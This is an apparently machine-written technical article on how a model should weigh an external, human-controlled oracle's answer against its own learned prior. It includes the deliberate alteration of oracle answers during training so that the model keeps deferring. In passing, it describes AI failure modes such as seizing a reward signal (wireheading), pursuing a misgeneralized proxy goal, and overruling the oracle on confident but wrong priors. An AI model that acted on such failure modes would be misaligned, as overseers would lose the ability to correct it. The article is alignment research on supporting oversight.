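# Bayes-Optimal Weighting of an Oracle's Answer Against a Model's Own Prior

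## The oracle, the learned prior and the reason for altering answers

In machine learning, an oracle is an external evaluator that a model can query for an answer, such as how good a given outcome would be. A partly trained model also has its own guess. When the guess and the oracle's answer conflict, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how much weight to give each. The problem arises in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, because some designs leave the judgment of outcomes to an oracle under human control. Such a design works only if the model keeps using the oracle. Trainers may therefore deliberately alter some of the oracle's answers, hoping that a model that cannot predict the answers from what it has already learned will come to depend on them.

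Suppose that a model manages the heating of a large office building and has two plans for the winter, A and B, one of which is better by the designers' standard. The model can ask the oracle which one, or it can go by its learned prior, the probability distribution over the right answer that it holds before the oracle replies. Suppose the prior favours plan A and gives it probability q, called the prior accuracy. Assume also that the prior is calibrated, so that when the model gives its favourite plan a probability of 80%, that plan is the better one 80% of the time. The prior accuracy ranges from 0.5, where the prior is no better than a coin toss, to 1, where the oracle can't add any information.

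### Why keep the utility function outside the model

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better ones, and an agent built around it picks the plan with the highest number. For most real goals, nobody knows how to write this function. Programmers have a similar, smaller problem when one function in a program doesn't work. They can still run the program if they pause it each time it reaches the broken function, work out a sensible value by hand, enter it and let the program continue.

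One alignment proposal applies this trick to the utility function. The AI pauses, sends a person a description of a possible future, and takes the number in the reply as that future's utility. People answer slowly, so the AI learns quick approximations to their answers. It plans with these approximations, consults the person when an approximation is uncertain or the stakes are high, and uses the replies to correct the approximations. The person may also refuse to answer. For example, "The heating bill falls by half" could describe a future in which the tenants freeze, so a careful evaluator would decline to rate it until the description included what happens to them.

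One objection is that no description can cover the whole future, and a plan can earn a high rating because its description omits the bad parts or words them persuasively. Another is that the AI may represent the world in concepts that people do not share, which would make an honest description hard to produce. Refusal helps against vague or overlong descriptions, but much less against clear, misleading ones.

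An older reason for the separation is that an agent seeking a high reward signal has a motive to seize the signal, a failure known as wireheading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits Daniel Dewey with an alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, which judges outcomes with a utility function instead of trying to predict a reward signal. Such an agent favors a future in which it has taken over the reward button only if its utility function rates that future highly. Dewey's agents can still learn their utility function over time. This design does not make them harmless, since they could have a motive to drug people if that made their job easier.

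### Why the model will have an evaluator of its own

There is a good argument that any capable agent will contain a learned model of what is valuable, even if its utility function is kept outside the agent. The argument starts from the question of what a hand-written utility function would take as its input.

The reward function could use the agent's sensor readings, but then the designers must know in advance what success looks like in those readings, and anything the sensors miss doesn't affect the score. A heating system judged by its thermometers, for example, isn't scored on rooms without one. The function could instead use the agent's internal model of the world. This solves the problem of the unseen rooms, but the designers must understand that model before it exists and keep up as learning changes it. Neither problem arises in chess and Go, because their rules are fixed and anyone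 can compute who has won. Even there, programs need estimates for unfinished games, and AlphaGo used a learned one. Outside such games, the practical option is to learn the function from examples. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also starts from the premise that the designer's true reward function is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy, such as a neural network fitted to people's choices.

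An internal proxy here means a learned stand-in for the oracle that lets the model act without querying it. Language models seem to form something like this unprompted. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a small predictor, trained on a model's internal states, that estimates the reward an external verifier is likely to give. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that less than 1% of neurons were enough for such a prediction. They set the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, whereas zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one layer they tested, zeroing the value neurons hardly changed factual recall. Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary,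 partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that simply carry large activations. The prediction also covers only whether a response will be correct, which is far narrower than the utility of a plan.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, deliberately built in the proxy. Their agent moved around a small grid and received a reward from a "caregiver" each time it reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, but one with an internal model of the caregiver's rewards did as well as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. When the experimenters trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, however, the agent learned to run in loops that scored well on the internal model, and it reached the square less often.

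A proxy is useful if it tracks its goal well, but a poor one can end up replacing that goal. Planning makes this worse because searching for the highest-scoring plan also favors plans that the proxy overrates.

### When the oracle and the proxy agree

If, in the example of the two heating plans, the oracle is always accurate and the model's proxy names the same plan as the oracle on every training case, then a policy that follows the oracle and a policy that follows the proxy make identical choices and incur identical task losses. The training signal therefore does not favour following the oracle. If consulting the oracle also adds a loss c per query, in the same units as the task loss, the proxy policy has a lower total loss by c on every choice. Training would then push the model away from the oracle, even though the oracle is always accurate.

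A close parallel from maze experiments suggests that a few disagreements between two goals may be too few for training to teach the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, going to the corner works as well as going to the cheese, so training does nothing to discourage this proxy goal. They proved that a policy that pursues only the proxy goal can still count as approximately optimal if the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall from the best score that training tolerates. In the experiments, standard training kept producing the proxy goal until around 10% of the mazes distinguished the two. The figure was similar in a second environment and about 1% in a third.

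Language models show a related effect when they answer questions from a supplied text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on many questions whose answers it already knows makes it rely so much more on memory that it tends to ignore the text.

### Altering the answers

The obvious remedy is to make the oracle's answer and the model's prior disagree. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) did this by swapping named entities in passages of text so that they contradicted what a model had memorized. Training on the swapped passages taught models to rely on the passage over their memory, cut hallucination to negligible levels, and improved a standard accuracy score by 4% to 7% on unfamiliar data. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) made the swaps more carefully, using a language model to generate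 plausible wrong answers and rewriting the passages to match.

Two quantities describe such a scheme. The perturbation rate, ε, is the share of training queries on which trainers replace the oracle's true answer with another. The perturbation distribution, ν, gives the probability of showing each wrong answer when a replacement occurs, given the truth. With two plans, ν is trivial, because if A is better the only wrong answer is B. With a third plan, C, ν matters. When A is best, trainers might show B in 90% of replacements and C in the rest, or show each half the time. A model that has learned the pattern can draw different conclusions from the same answer in these two cases.

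In the mazes that separated the goals, the true goal still earned the reward. An altered answer, however, separates the oracle from the proxy by making the oracle wrong. Whether the disagreement teaches the model to trust the oracle therefore depends on whether the loss compares the model's output with the altered answer or with the truth. The calculations below score the model against the truth.

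### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose the model favours plan A with q = 0.8, and trainers alter one answer in ten, so ε = 0.1. The model queries the oracle, which names B. How probable is it now that B is better?

In 1,000 choices like this one, A is better in 800 and B in 200. Trainers alter a tenth of the answers in each group.

| Better plan | Choices | Oracle names A | Oracle names B |
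|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The oracle names B 260 times, and B is better in 180 of those cases, so the probability that B is better when the oracle names it is about 69%. The oracle names A 740 times and is right in 720 of them, or about 97%.

Bayes' rule is this count written as a formula. The *prior* is the probability before the answer arrives, here 0.2 for B. The *likelihood* is the probability of seeing that answer if a given plan is better: 0.9 if B is, and 0.1 if A is. The *posterior* is the probability afterwards:

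P(B better | oracle names B) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

The rule is often easier to use in odds form. The prior odds on B are 1 to 4, and the oracle's answer is nine times as probable if B is better, so the posterior odds are 9 to 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of one term from the prior and one from the oracle. Xu and colleagues use this form to explain why a single number could be enough to predict whether a model's response will be correct.

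### Three policies and three losses

With full deference, the model always queries the oracle and acts on its answer. At the other extreme, the model ignores the oracle and acts on its prior alone. With partial deference, it blends the answer with its prior, follows only some answers, or queries only in some cases.

Over the 1,000 choices above, full deference picks the worse plan 100 times and uses 1,000 queries, while ignoring the oracle picks it 200 times and uses none. Partial deference starts to differ from full deference when the model's prior is stronger. If the model had given plan A 95%, the same answer from the oracle would have raised B to only about 32%, and A would have remained the better choice.

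How much a policy loses depends also on how the trainers measure error.

- *0-1 loss* is 1 for the wrong plan and 0 for the right one. It looks only at the choice.
- *Squared loss* applies when the model reports a probability. It is the square of the gap between that probability and what turned out to be the case, counted as 1 or 0.
- *Logarithmic loss*, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

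The table gives the expected loss after the oracle names B, excluding the query cost. The last column is for a model that then reports B as certain.

| Loss | Best response | Expected loss | Expected loss if B is reported as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | choose B | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Squared | report 0.69 for B | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Logarithmic (natural log) | report 0.69 for B | 0.62 | infinite |

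Under 0-1 loss, a model that blends the oracle's answer with its own prior makes the same choice here as one that simply obeys the oracle, so their losses are equal. Squared loss and log loss penalize blind obedience. For squared loss, the best report is always the posterior mean, a textbook result that *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses to define its ideal predictor. On a yes-or-no question, the posterior mean is the posterior probability, which is also the best report under log loss. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*: the expected log loss exceeds its lowest achievable value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones and is zero only when they match.

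### What "Bayes-optimal" means

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the lowest expected loss under the training distribution, which here includes the mix of choices, the rate and pattern of alterations, and the penalty for a query. If any of these changes, a different policy may be optimal.

A Bayes-optimal model is not necessarily safe, because the "truth" in these calculations is whatever the oracle would have answered without the alteration. If the person behind the oracle was misled by a flattering description of plan B, the model can reproduce that mistake very accurately.

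Training may also fail to find the policy. Genewein and colleagues' result requires that the network be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian predictor and that training fully converge. They add that a real model may also fall short because of limited data or unfamiliar inputs. They expect models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but that progress can be uneven. In a small-scale experiment in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning taught a transformer to use the information in its prompt but not to disregard it when it was irrelevant.

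## Whether the loss follows the altered answer or the truth

When trainers alter an oracle's answer, the loss can compare the model's output with either the original answer or the altered one. Truth-scored training always uses the original, true answer, while answer-scored training uses the answer the oracle showed, altered or not. The two rules differ only on the share ε of queries that the trainers altered, but this difference can reverse the effect of the alterations.

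### One alteration, two losses

Suppose a heating model gives plan A a probability of 95% and queries are free. The table shows how many of 1,000 choices count as wrong under each rule.

| Perturbation rate | Answer-scored, model copies the oracle | Answer-scored, model ignores the oracle | Truth-scored, model copies the oracle | Truth-scored, model ignores the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
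| 10% | 0 | 140 | 100 | 50 |
| 30% | 0 | 320 | 300 | 50 |

In answer-scored training, copying the shown answer gives zero loss at every perturbation rate and for every prior, because the shown answer is the target. A model that ignores the oracle does worse as the rate rises. It misses when the trainers altered an answer that it would have got right, and also when they left alone an answer that it would have got wrong. Its expected 0-1 loss is therefore

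qε + (1 − q)(1 − ε).

A model that is certain of the truth has a q of 1 and a loss of ε. If the trainers alter one answer in ten, this model knows the better plan every time but still loses on a tenth of its choices. Learning more about heating can't help, because the model is missing only which answers the trainers altered, and it can learn that only from the oracle's answer. This assumes the alterations are unpredictable. If the trainers altered only the answers about buildings with basements, the model could learn the pattern and again do without the oracle.

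The same formula can be written as (1 − q) + ε(2q − 1), which shows that the advantage of copying grows with the perturbation rate ε. It grows fastest for the models with the best priors, which gain the least from copying when ε = 0. If each query carries a penalty c, copying still beats ignoring the oracle as long as c is smaller than this advantage.

When the loss is scored against the truth, altered answers are noise. Copying then loses ε and ignoring the oracle loses 1 − q, so each extra point of perturbation reduces the advantage of copying by a point. In the table, altering a tenth of the answers is enough to make copying lose twice as much as ignoring the oracle. No policy gains from the noise, but a model can do better than blind copying by weighing each answer against its prior.

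The two scoring rules differ most when trainers alter half of the answers. Any model that ignores the oracle then loses on half of its choices under answer scoring, however much it knows, whereas under truth scoring the oracle's answer gives no information about the truth.

### When the model cannot tell which rule applies

Real training could easily mix the two rules. Suppose the trainers intend to score the heating model's plans against the shown answers, but some plans get their score later, based on how the winter turned out. Let λ be the share of altered episodes in which the loss follows the shown answer. In the other altered episodes the loss follows the truth, and the model cannot tell the two kinds of altered episodes apart.

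The interesting case is the one where the oracle contradicts the model's favourite by naming B. There are three ways this can come about:

- B is better and the trainers altered nothing. The probability is (1 − ε)(1 − q), and the target is B.
- A is better, the trainers altered the answer, and the loss follows the shown answer. The probability is λεq, and the target is B.
- A is better, the trainers altered the answer, and the loss follows the truth. The probability is (1 − λ)εq, and the target is A.

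Under 0-1 loss, the model should choose B when B is the more probable target, which means when (1 − ε)(1 − q) + λεq is greater than (1 − λ)εq. Collecting the terms gives

(1 − ε)(1 − q) > (1 − 2λ)εq.

The left side is never negative, and the right side is zero or less once λ reaches one half. Scoring half of the altered episodes by the shown answer is therefore always enough to make following the oracle the best choice, whatever the prior and the perturbation rate. (If λ is exactly one half and the model is certain of A, the two choices tie.)

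With a prior of 95% that A is better and a perturbation rate of 10%, the oracle names B in 140 of 1,000 choices. B is better in 45 of those 140.

| λ | Target is B | Target is A | Best choice | Best probability to report for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 95 | A | 32% |
| 0.2 | 64 | 76 | A | 46% |
| 0.4 | 83 | 57 | B | 59% |
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 47.5 | B | 66% |
| 1 | 140 | 0 | B | 100% |

The model should switch to the oracle's answer at a λ of about 0.26. If it were 99% sure of A, the switch would come at about 0.45. If it were 80% sure, it should follow the oracle even when λ is 0. The last column matters when the loss is squared or logarithmic. A model trained with λ at one half makes the same choices as a fully obedient one, but the probabilities it reports stay hedged until λ reaches 1.

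All of this assumes the model can't tell which rule applies. If the episodes scored by the winter's outcome had noticeably longer descriptions, for example, the model could learn to follow the oracle on short descriptions and use its own judgment on long ones. The average λ would then be a poor guide to either group.

### The memorization problem in meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each task's examples correspond to the oracle here, and the knowledge stored in the model's weights corresponds to the prior. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, described how a model can ignore the examples and still reach a low training loss if its weights let it work out the answer from the test input alone. They call this complete memorization when the predictions carry no information about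 the examples, given the input and the weights, so that swapping in different examples would leave every prediction unchanged.

One experiment by Yin and colleagues used images of 50 objects at random rotations. The model had to give each object's angle relative to a reference pose that differed from object to object. For an unfamiliar object, only the examples reveal the reference pose, but a network can memorize 50 reference poses. On 15 new objects, a standard method called MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39, compared with 2.26 for a version that penalized information stored in the weights. Yin and colleagues also found that the models that memorized had lower training error than the ones that used the examples, so minimizing training error favoured memorization.

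The usual fix is label randomization. If the model has to tell dogs from cats, dogs may be class 0 and cats class 1 in one task, and the numbers may be swapped in the next. Both the examples and the target follow the new numbering, so this is answer-scored training. With two classes, random numbering reverses the labels half the time, so a model that ignores the examples can do no better than chance. Yin and colleagues removed the randomization from a test with 20 handwritten characters per task and one example of each. MAML scored 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing, and their penalty on the weights raised the score to 83.3%.

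They wanted a penalty because randomization isn't always possible. Their example is a system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history. It could memorize the training patients and ignore the histories, but nobody can fix that by assigning random drugs to symptoms. An oracle that rates real plans poses a similar problem, since a random rating may not fit any sensible plan.

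Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, turned label randomization into a general method. One random key alters both the labels in the examples and the label used in the loss, so the model has to recover the key from the examples before it can answer. If only the examples were altered, the key would just be noise. The paper proves that, when the key is independent of the data and each altered label could have come from only one combination of key and true label, the key raises the lowest expected log loss of a model that sees only the input by exactly the key's entropy.

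Altering a tenth of the answers adds about 0.33 to this minimum, using natural logarithms, for a heating model that is certain of the truth, but only about 0.07 for one that is 80% sure. Alterations therefore raise the minimum most on questions that the model could already answer. The theorem does not cover the 80% case, because with only two plans an altered answer can look just like an unaltered one from a choice where B was better.

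Rajendran and colleagues measured the effect of shuffling class numbers separately from the effect of forming new groups of classes. On Mini-ImageNet photographs, sorted into five classes at a time, MAML scored 30.2% when each class always kept the same number, 42.7% when the numbers were shuffled within the same groups of five, and 46.0% when new groups were formed as well. On pictures of a robot hand holding an object the right or wrong way round, the three scores were 72.5%, 79.8% and 83.1%. Two other methods, which are unaffected by the numbering because they compare each image directly with the examples, gained nothing from shuffling the numbers alone. This suggests that MAML's gain came from blocking memorization.

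Memorization isn't inevitable in such settings. On handwritten characters with five classes per task, MAML reached 98.1% with fixed numbers and 98.7% with full shuffling. Rajendran and colleagues attribute the good result to sufficient training data. The much lower 7.8% above came from a harder version with 20 classes.

For the rotated objects, adding continuous random noise to the angles made MAML fit the data poorly. Choosing the noise from four fixed offsets instead cut the error from 3.74 to 2.34. A few distinct alterations may be easier for a model to recognize than a continuous range.

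*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) disputes how useful such noise is. It agrees that adding noise to both sets of labels makes a model depend more on the examples, by exactly the entropy of the noise, but argues that the new tasks contain no additional information. Altered answers can therefore make the heating model consult the oracle without teaching it anything about buildings.

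### Arbitrary labels in language models

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, but here too its prior may make them redundant. If the prompt contains an instruction to classify a review's sentiment and the labels are "positive" and "negative", the model hardly needs the examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar". They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets in this form, using about 30,000 symbols, and described the method as similar to the label changes in the meta-learning work.

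In the most relevant test, the examples in the prompt labeled positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, and an answer counted as correct if it followed the flipped labels. The symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance, mostly because they kept giving the ordinary label. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 points in the 62-billion model and 34.0 points in the 540-billion model.

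Those gains are large, but they only brought the average to around chance. On a few datasets, the tuned models followed the flipped labels much more often than not. Training on arbitrary symbols, where the prior gives no guidance, seems to have only partly prepared the models for flipped labels that contradict the prior. Trainers who want a model to follow an oracle over its own strong prior probably need to include such conflicts in training.

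Wei and colleagues also varied the share of symbol-tuning data mixed with ordinary instruction data. A share of about 16% was enough to change performance considerably on ordinary unseen tasks, and larger shares added little, but flipped-label accuracy kept rising with the share. Symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy on unseen tasks with normal labels and instructions from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly.

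### Passages with altered facts

Question answering from a supplied passage is closer to the oracle problem, because the passage makes a definite claim and the model may remember a different one. The entity swaps in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* were answer-scored, since training treated the substitute name as the correct answer. The altered examples were only a quarter as numerous as the original training examples. The paper measures their effect with a memorization ratio, which is how often the model gives the original name when it gives either that name or the substitute. On altered versions of the training questions, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on the unaltered training questions also fell, from 70.9% to 64.9%, as expected if memory had been helping there.

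The same paper reports something close to a truth-scored experiment. The models trained with passages from further down the search engine's ranking, which contained the answer less often, but their target was still the correct answer. The worse the training passages were, the more the models ignored a passage that contradicted their memory. Training with an unreliable source and a truthful target thus taught them to rely on their own memory. The parallel is imperfect because a poor passage often lacks the answer, while an altered oracle gives a definite wrong one.

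*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) used both targets at once. If the passage said that Brazil borders Belarus and Romania, the model had to produce two labelled answers, "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. Half of the scoring follows the altered answer and half follows the truth, but because each answer has its own label, the model doesn't have to compromise between them.

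They also trained models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage was empty or irrelevant. For models that gave a single answer, accuracy in following altered passages was 66.8% with ordinary training, 79.6% with altered passages added, and 85.0% with both altered passages and unanswerable cases added. Accuracy on unaltered passages barely changed, from 79.3% to 78.3%. The two-answer model needed both kinds of extra data to separate its answers. With altered passages alone, its two answers were identical on 92% of altered test passages. Adding the unanswerable cases reduced this to 18%.

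The choice of target also determines what counts as an error in newer work. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, treat a false passage as misleading in some tests and as the desired source in others, and adjust a model's internal activity to steer it either way. Their method acts on attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. In a small model, they found four heads for which switching off any one made the model follow a one-sentence false claim more often. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, switching off either of two of these heads made the model follow it less often. These results are a reason not to assume that training simply raises a single internal level of trust in the source.

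Reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs instead of supplying them, can also train models on altered passages. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started from facts in a public database, replaced the last part of some with a similar but false entity, and had GPT-4o write a passage around each. The model earned a reward when its short answer matched the passage. These counterfactual questions were one of four kinds in a set of 10,000. The others had plain passages, passages requiring several steps of reasoning, and relevant passages mixed with distracting ones. The training raised the overall score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 11 tasks by 22.6%.

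### Shortcuts

In answer-scored training, copying the oracle is the best policy when the oracle's answer is exactly what the model has to output. Often, though, the answer is only one of the things the model needs to work out its output. For example, the heating model may query the oracle for the rating of one plan and then have to compare that plan with two others. A model that has learned only to repeat the oracle's answer will do badly at this, even if it gives that answer full weight.

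*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* shows how easily fine-tuning can produce this mistake. The paper first trains a small transformer on a network of invented facts until it can chain two of them together, then fine-tunes it on questions that begin with a false premise. A similar question about real places might suppose that Paris is in Italy and ask which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The right answer is Italy, which is also the country named in the premise. If the premise instead says that New York is in Canada, the right answer is still France.

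The model quickly learned to repeat the entity in the premise, which gave it high accuracy on questions of the first kind, though this fell again as training went on. It never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, even though they made up a third of the fine-tuning data. To check whether any fine-tuning would have done similar damage, the researchers taught the same model to write out its intermediate steps. It learned this perfectly, so the problem seems specific to overriding stored facts.

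The timing of the false-premise questions made a large difference. Mixing them into the original training brought accuracy close to 100% even on the worst of the three question types. Marking those questions with a special symbol made the model learn faster. The paper warns, however, that adding counterfactual data this early can harm performance on factual tasks.

Larger models had a different weakness. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions when the premise contradicted its stored facts about cause and effect, and fine-tuning on 160 examples helped only marginally. The same fine-tuning raised accuracy from between 60% and 75% to about 90% when the premises only added new information. The paper suggests that production models lean towards their stored facts because developers train them to be factual. If so, they would have had a lot of training scored against the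 truth before receiving their first altered answer.

Si and colleagues ran into another shortcut in early experiments that rewarded only short answers. Their models began copying pieces of the passage and lost the ability to write longer responses. The final method also requires a long answer, and rewards it if the model can reach the correct short answer from the long one alone. Their comparison models also show that a model can become better at following altered passages but worse at using ordinary ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama model's exact-match score on one set of counterfactual questions from 49.2% to 65.1%, but lowered it from 31.1% to 19.2% on questions with ordinary retrieved passages.

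Trainers who alter an oracle's answers can guard against some of this by including queries whose answers are irrelevant to the choice, and choices that require combining several answers. The toy experiment suggests that such cases may not be enough if they appear only at the end of training.

### Rewarding a model for acting on wrong evaluations

One objection to answer-scored training is that it seems to remove the judgment that could catch a mistaken or hijacked oracle. If the trainers alter the oracle's answer to favour a plan that would leave the tenants freezing, the model gets the lowest loss by choosing that plan, even when its prior correctly favours another.

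Truth-scored training lets the model overrule the oracle whenever its own prior is strong enough. This helps if the prior is good, but the evaluator was kept outside the model because the model's internal proxy might be confidently wrong. Suppose the heating model has learned that low bills are what matters, and in training this nearly always agreed with the oracle. In an unusually cold winter, it could be 99% sure of a terrible plan, because its confidence was calibrated on the training cases and doesn't reflect how this case differs. A model that follows the oracle only when unsure would go ahead with the plan, whereas one trained to copy the oracle would stop if the person behind it said no.

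The benefit therefore depends on the oracle being more trustworthy than the model when they disagree. Once the alterations stop, the only wrong answers left are the oracle's own, and a copying model acts on all of them. If someone gains control of the channel, the model acts on their answers too. Neither problem shows up in the training loss, because copying scores zero however bad the answers are.

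Trainers can contain some of the danger more easily by restricting altered answers to simulated buildings, where a bad plan harms nobody. They can also give the model two outputs, as Neeman and colleagues did, so that it acts on the oracle's answer and separately reports its own estimate. If the oracle named plan B, the heating model would carry out plan B but report that it had put 95% on plan A, and a person could investigate the disagreement before winter. But the second output must be trained on true answers, which also improves the internal proxy that the model could use to act without the oracle.

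## How the perturbation rate sets the weight on the oracle

In truth-scored training, altered answers are noise, so the more common they are, the less weight the model should give the oracle's answer. The noise level at which the model should stop following the oracle depends on how sure the model already is. The calculations below assume truth-scored training and free queries (c = 0), so the model always sees the oracle's answer and only has to decide how to use it.

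### The odds after a contradiction

Write û for the model's favourite answer and o for the answer the oracle shows, and suppose that the two differ. The learned prior gives them probabilities p(û) and p(o). If one of the two is right, there are two ways in which o could have appeared:

- The right answer is o and the trainers left it alone. The probability is p(o)(1 − ε).
- The right answer is û, the trainers altered it, and the replacement was o. The probability is p(û) ε ν(o | û).

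Dividing the first by the second gives the posterior odds that o is right, against û:

[p(o) / p(û)] × [(1 − ε) / (ε ν(o | û))]

The first fraction is the prior odds, which are below 1 because û is more probable than o under the prior. The second measures how strongly the oracle's answer supports o. With two possible answers, ν(o | û) is 1, and the second fraction is 99 at a perturbation rate of 1%, 9 at 10%, about 2.3 at 30% and 1 at 50%. With more than two, the trainers may have altered a third answer into o. That possibility lowers the posterior probability of both o and û but doesn't change the ratio between them.

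For the heating model with two plans, p(û) is the prior accuracy q and p(o) is 1 − q. The oracle's plan is then the more probable one if

(1 − q)(1 − ε) > qε.

Multiplying out the left side gives 1 − q − ε + qε, the two qε terms cancel, and the condition becomes

q < 1 − ε.

The oracle's answer is true with probability 1 − ε, so when the oracle contradicts the model, the model should follow it exactly when the model's own preferred answer has a lower probability than 1 − ε of being right. If trainers alter 1% of the answers, a model that is 98% sure of plan A should switch to plan B when the oracle names it. If they alter 30%, a model that is 75% sure of plan A should stay with it.

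### Ten plans instead of two

The threshold stays at q < 1 − ε however many plans there are, provided the trainers pick replacements uniformly and the prior is uniform over the rival plans. Adding plans lowers each rival's prior probability, but it also lowers the chance that an altered answer lands on that rival, by the same factor. With ten plans and a prior accuracy of 0.8, the other nine share the remaining 0.2, so each has a probability of about 0.02. Here p(o) is (1 − q)/9 and ν(o | û) is 1/9, so the factors of 1/9 cancel. With K possible answers, the factor is 1/(K − 1) in both terms and cancels in the same way.

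The table covers 9,000 choices among ten plans, A to J, with a perturbation rate of 10%. Plan A is the favourite, and the oracle's answer is J.

| Best plan | Times the oracle names J, if q = 0.8 | Posterior | Times the oracle names J, if q = 0.95 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 180 | 65% | 45 | 31% |
| A | 80 | 29% | 95 | 66% |
| One of the other eight | 18 | 6% | 4 | 3% |

At a prior accuracy of 0.8, the model should switch to J. At 0.95 it should stay with A, although the oracle's answer has raised the probability of J from about half a percent to 31%. The other eight plans are never the best choice, because each is as likely as A to be altered into J but started with a lower probability than A.

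The number of plans matters more when the oracle agrees with the model. With q at 0.8, agreement raises the probability of A to about 97% with two plans and 99.7% with ten, because with ten plans an altered answer would match A only one time in nine.

The cancellation holds only if trainers choose replacements uniformly and the prior is uniform over the rivals. If either assumption fails, the threshold moves, as the next section shows.

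### Confidence that varies from case to case

A real model is surer about some choices than others, so it has to compare its confidence with 1 − ε for each choice. Suppose the heating model is 99% sure on half of its choices and 70% sure on the rest, and trainers alter a tenth of the oracle's answers. If the model always follows the oracle, it gets 10% of the choices wrong, and if it always ignores the oracle, it gets 15.5% wrong. If it follows the oracle only where it is 70% sure, it gets 5.5% wrong, and it defers partially overall even though it either follows or ignores the oracle on each choice.

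The same comparison appears in research on "learning to defer", in which a classifier either answers or hands the case to a human expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the optimal rule under 0-1 loss, which is to defer if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's highest probability for any label. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the rule to several experts, so that whichever of the classifier and the experts is most confident should answer.

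These classifiers decide before they see the expert's answer, whereas the heating model decides afterwards. Under 0-1 loss and the uniform assumptions, the timing makes no difference, because there is nothing to decide if the oracle agrees, and the threshold is the same as before if it disagrees.

Mou and colleagues also let the expert's reliability change over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The perturbation rate can vary too. If trainers alter more answers about old buildings than about new ones, and the model can tell which kind a question is about, it should use a different threshold for each.

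Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, applied the posterior to image labelling. A person gave one label, and a classifier gave a probability for every label. For each candidate label, they multiplied the classifier's probability by how often people give the observed label when the candidate is correct. This assumes that, for a given true label, the person's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. The assumption is only roughly true of people, but it holds exactly for an oracle whose trainers pick alterations at random.

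On one set of photographs, the classifier alone had an error rate of 6.10%, the people 4.62% and the combination 2.85%. On a harder set with distorted images, the rates were 11.1%, 9.99% and 6.62%. The classifier was less accurate than the people but still helped, because it was sometimes confident where they were wrong.

Kerrigan and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on calibration. They made the same classifier more or less confident without changing which label it ranked first, so its accuracy stayed the same. The combination's error rate approached the classifier's own when the classifier was overconfident, and the human's when it was underconfident. An overconfident heating model would likewise ignore the oracle too often. If it assigns 95% probability to answers that are right only 80% of the time, and trainers alter a tenth of the oracle's answers, it will keep its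 own answer and get 20% of those choices wrong, whereas following the oracle would get 10% wrong.

### When the best response is partial weight

Under 0-1 loss, only the final choice counts, so posteriors of 51% and 99% lead to the same action. Choosing at random between the options doesn't help. In the first section's example, the oracle's answer raised plan B's probability to 69%. Always choosing B there is wrong 31% of the time, but choosing B 69% of the time and A otherwise is wrong about 43% of the time.

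The posterior combines the oracle's answer with the prior, and it is the best report under both squared and log loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call losses with this property strictly proper scoring rules.

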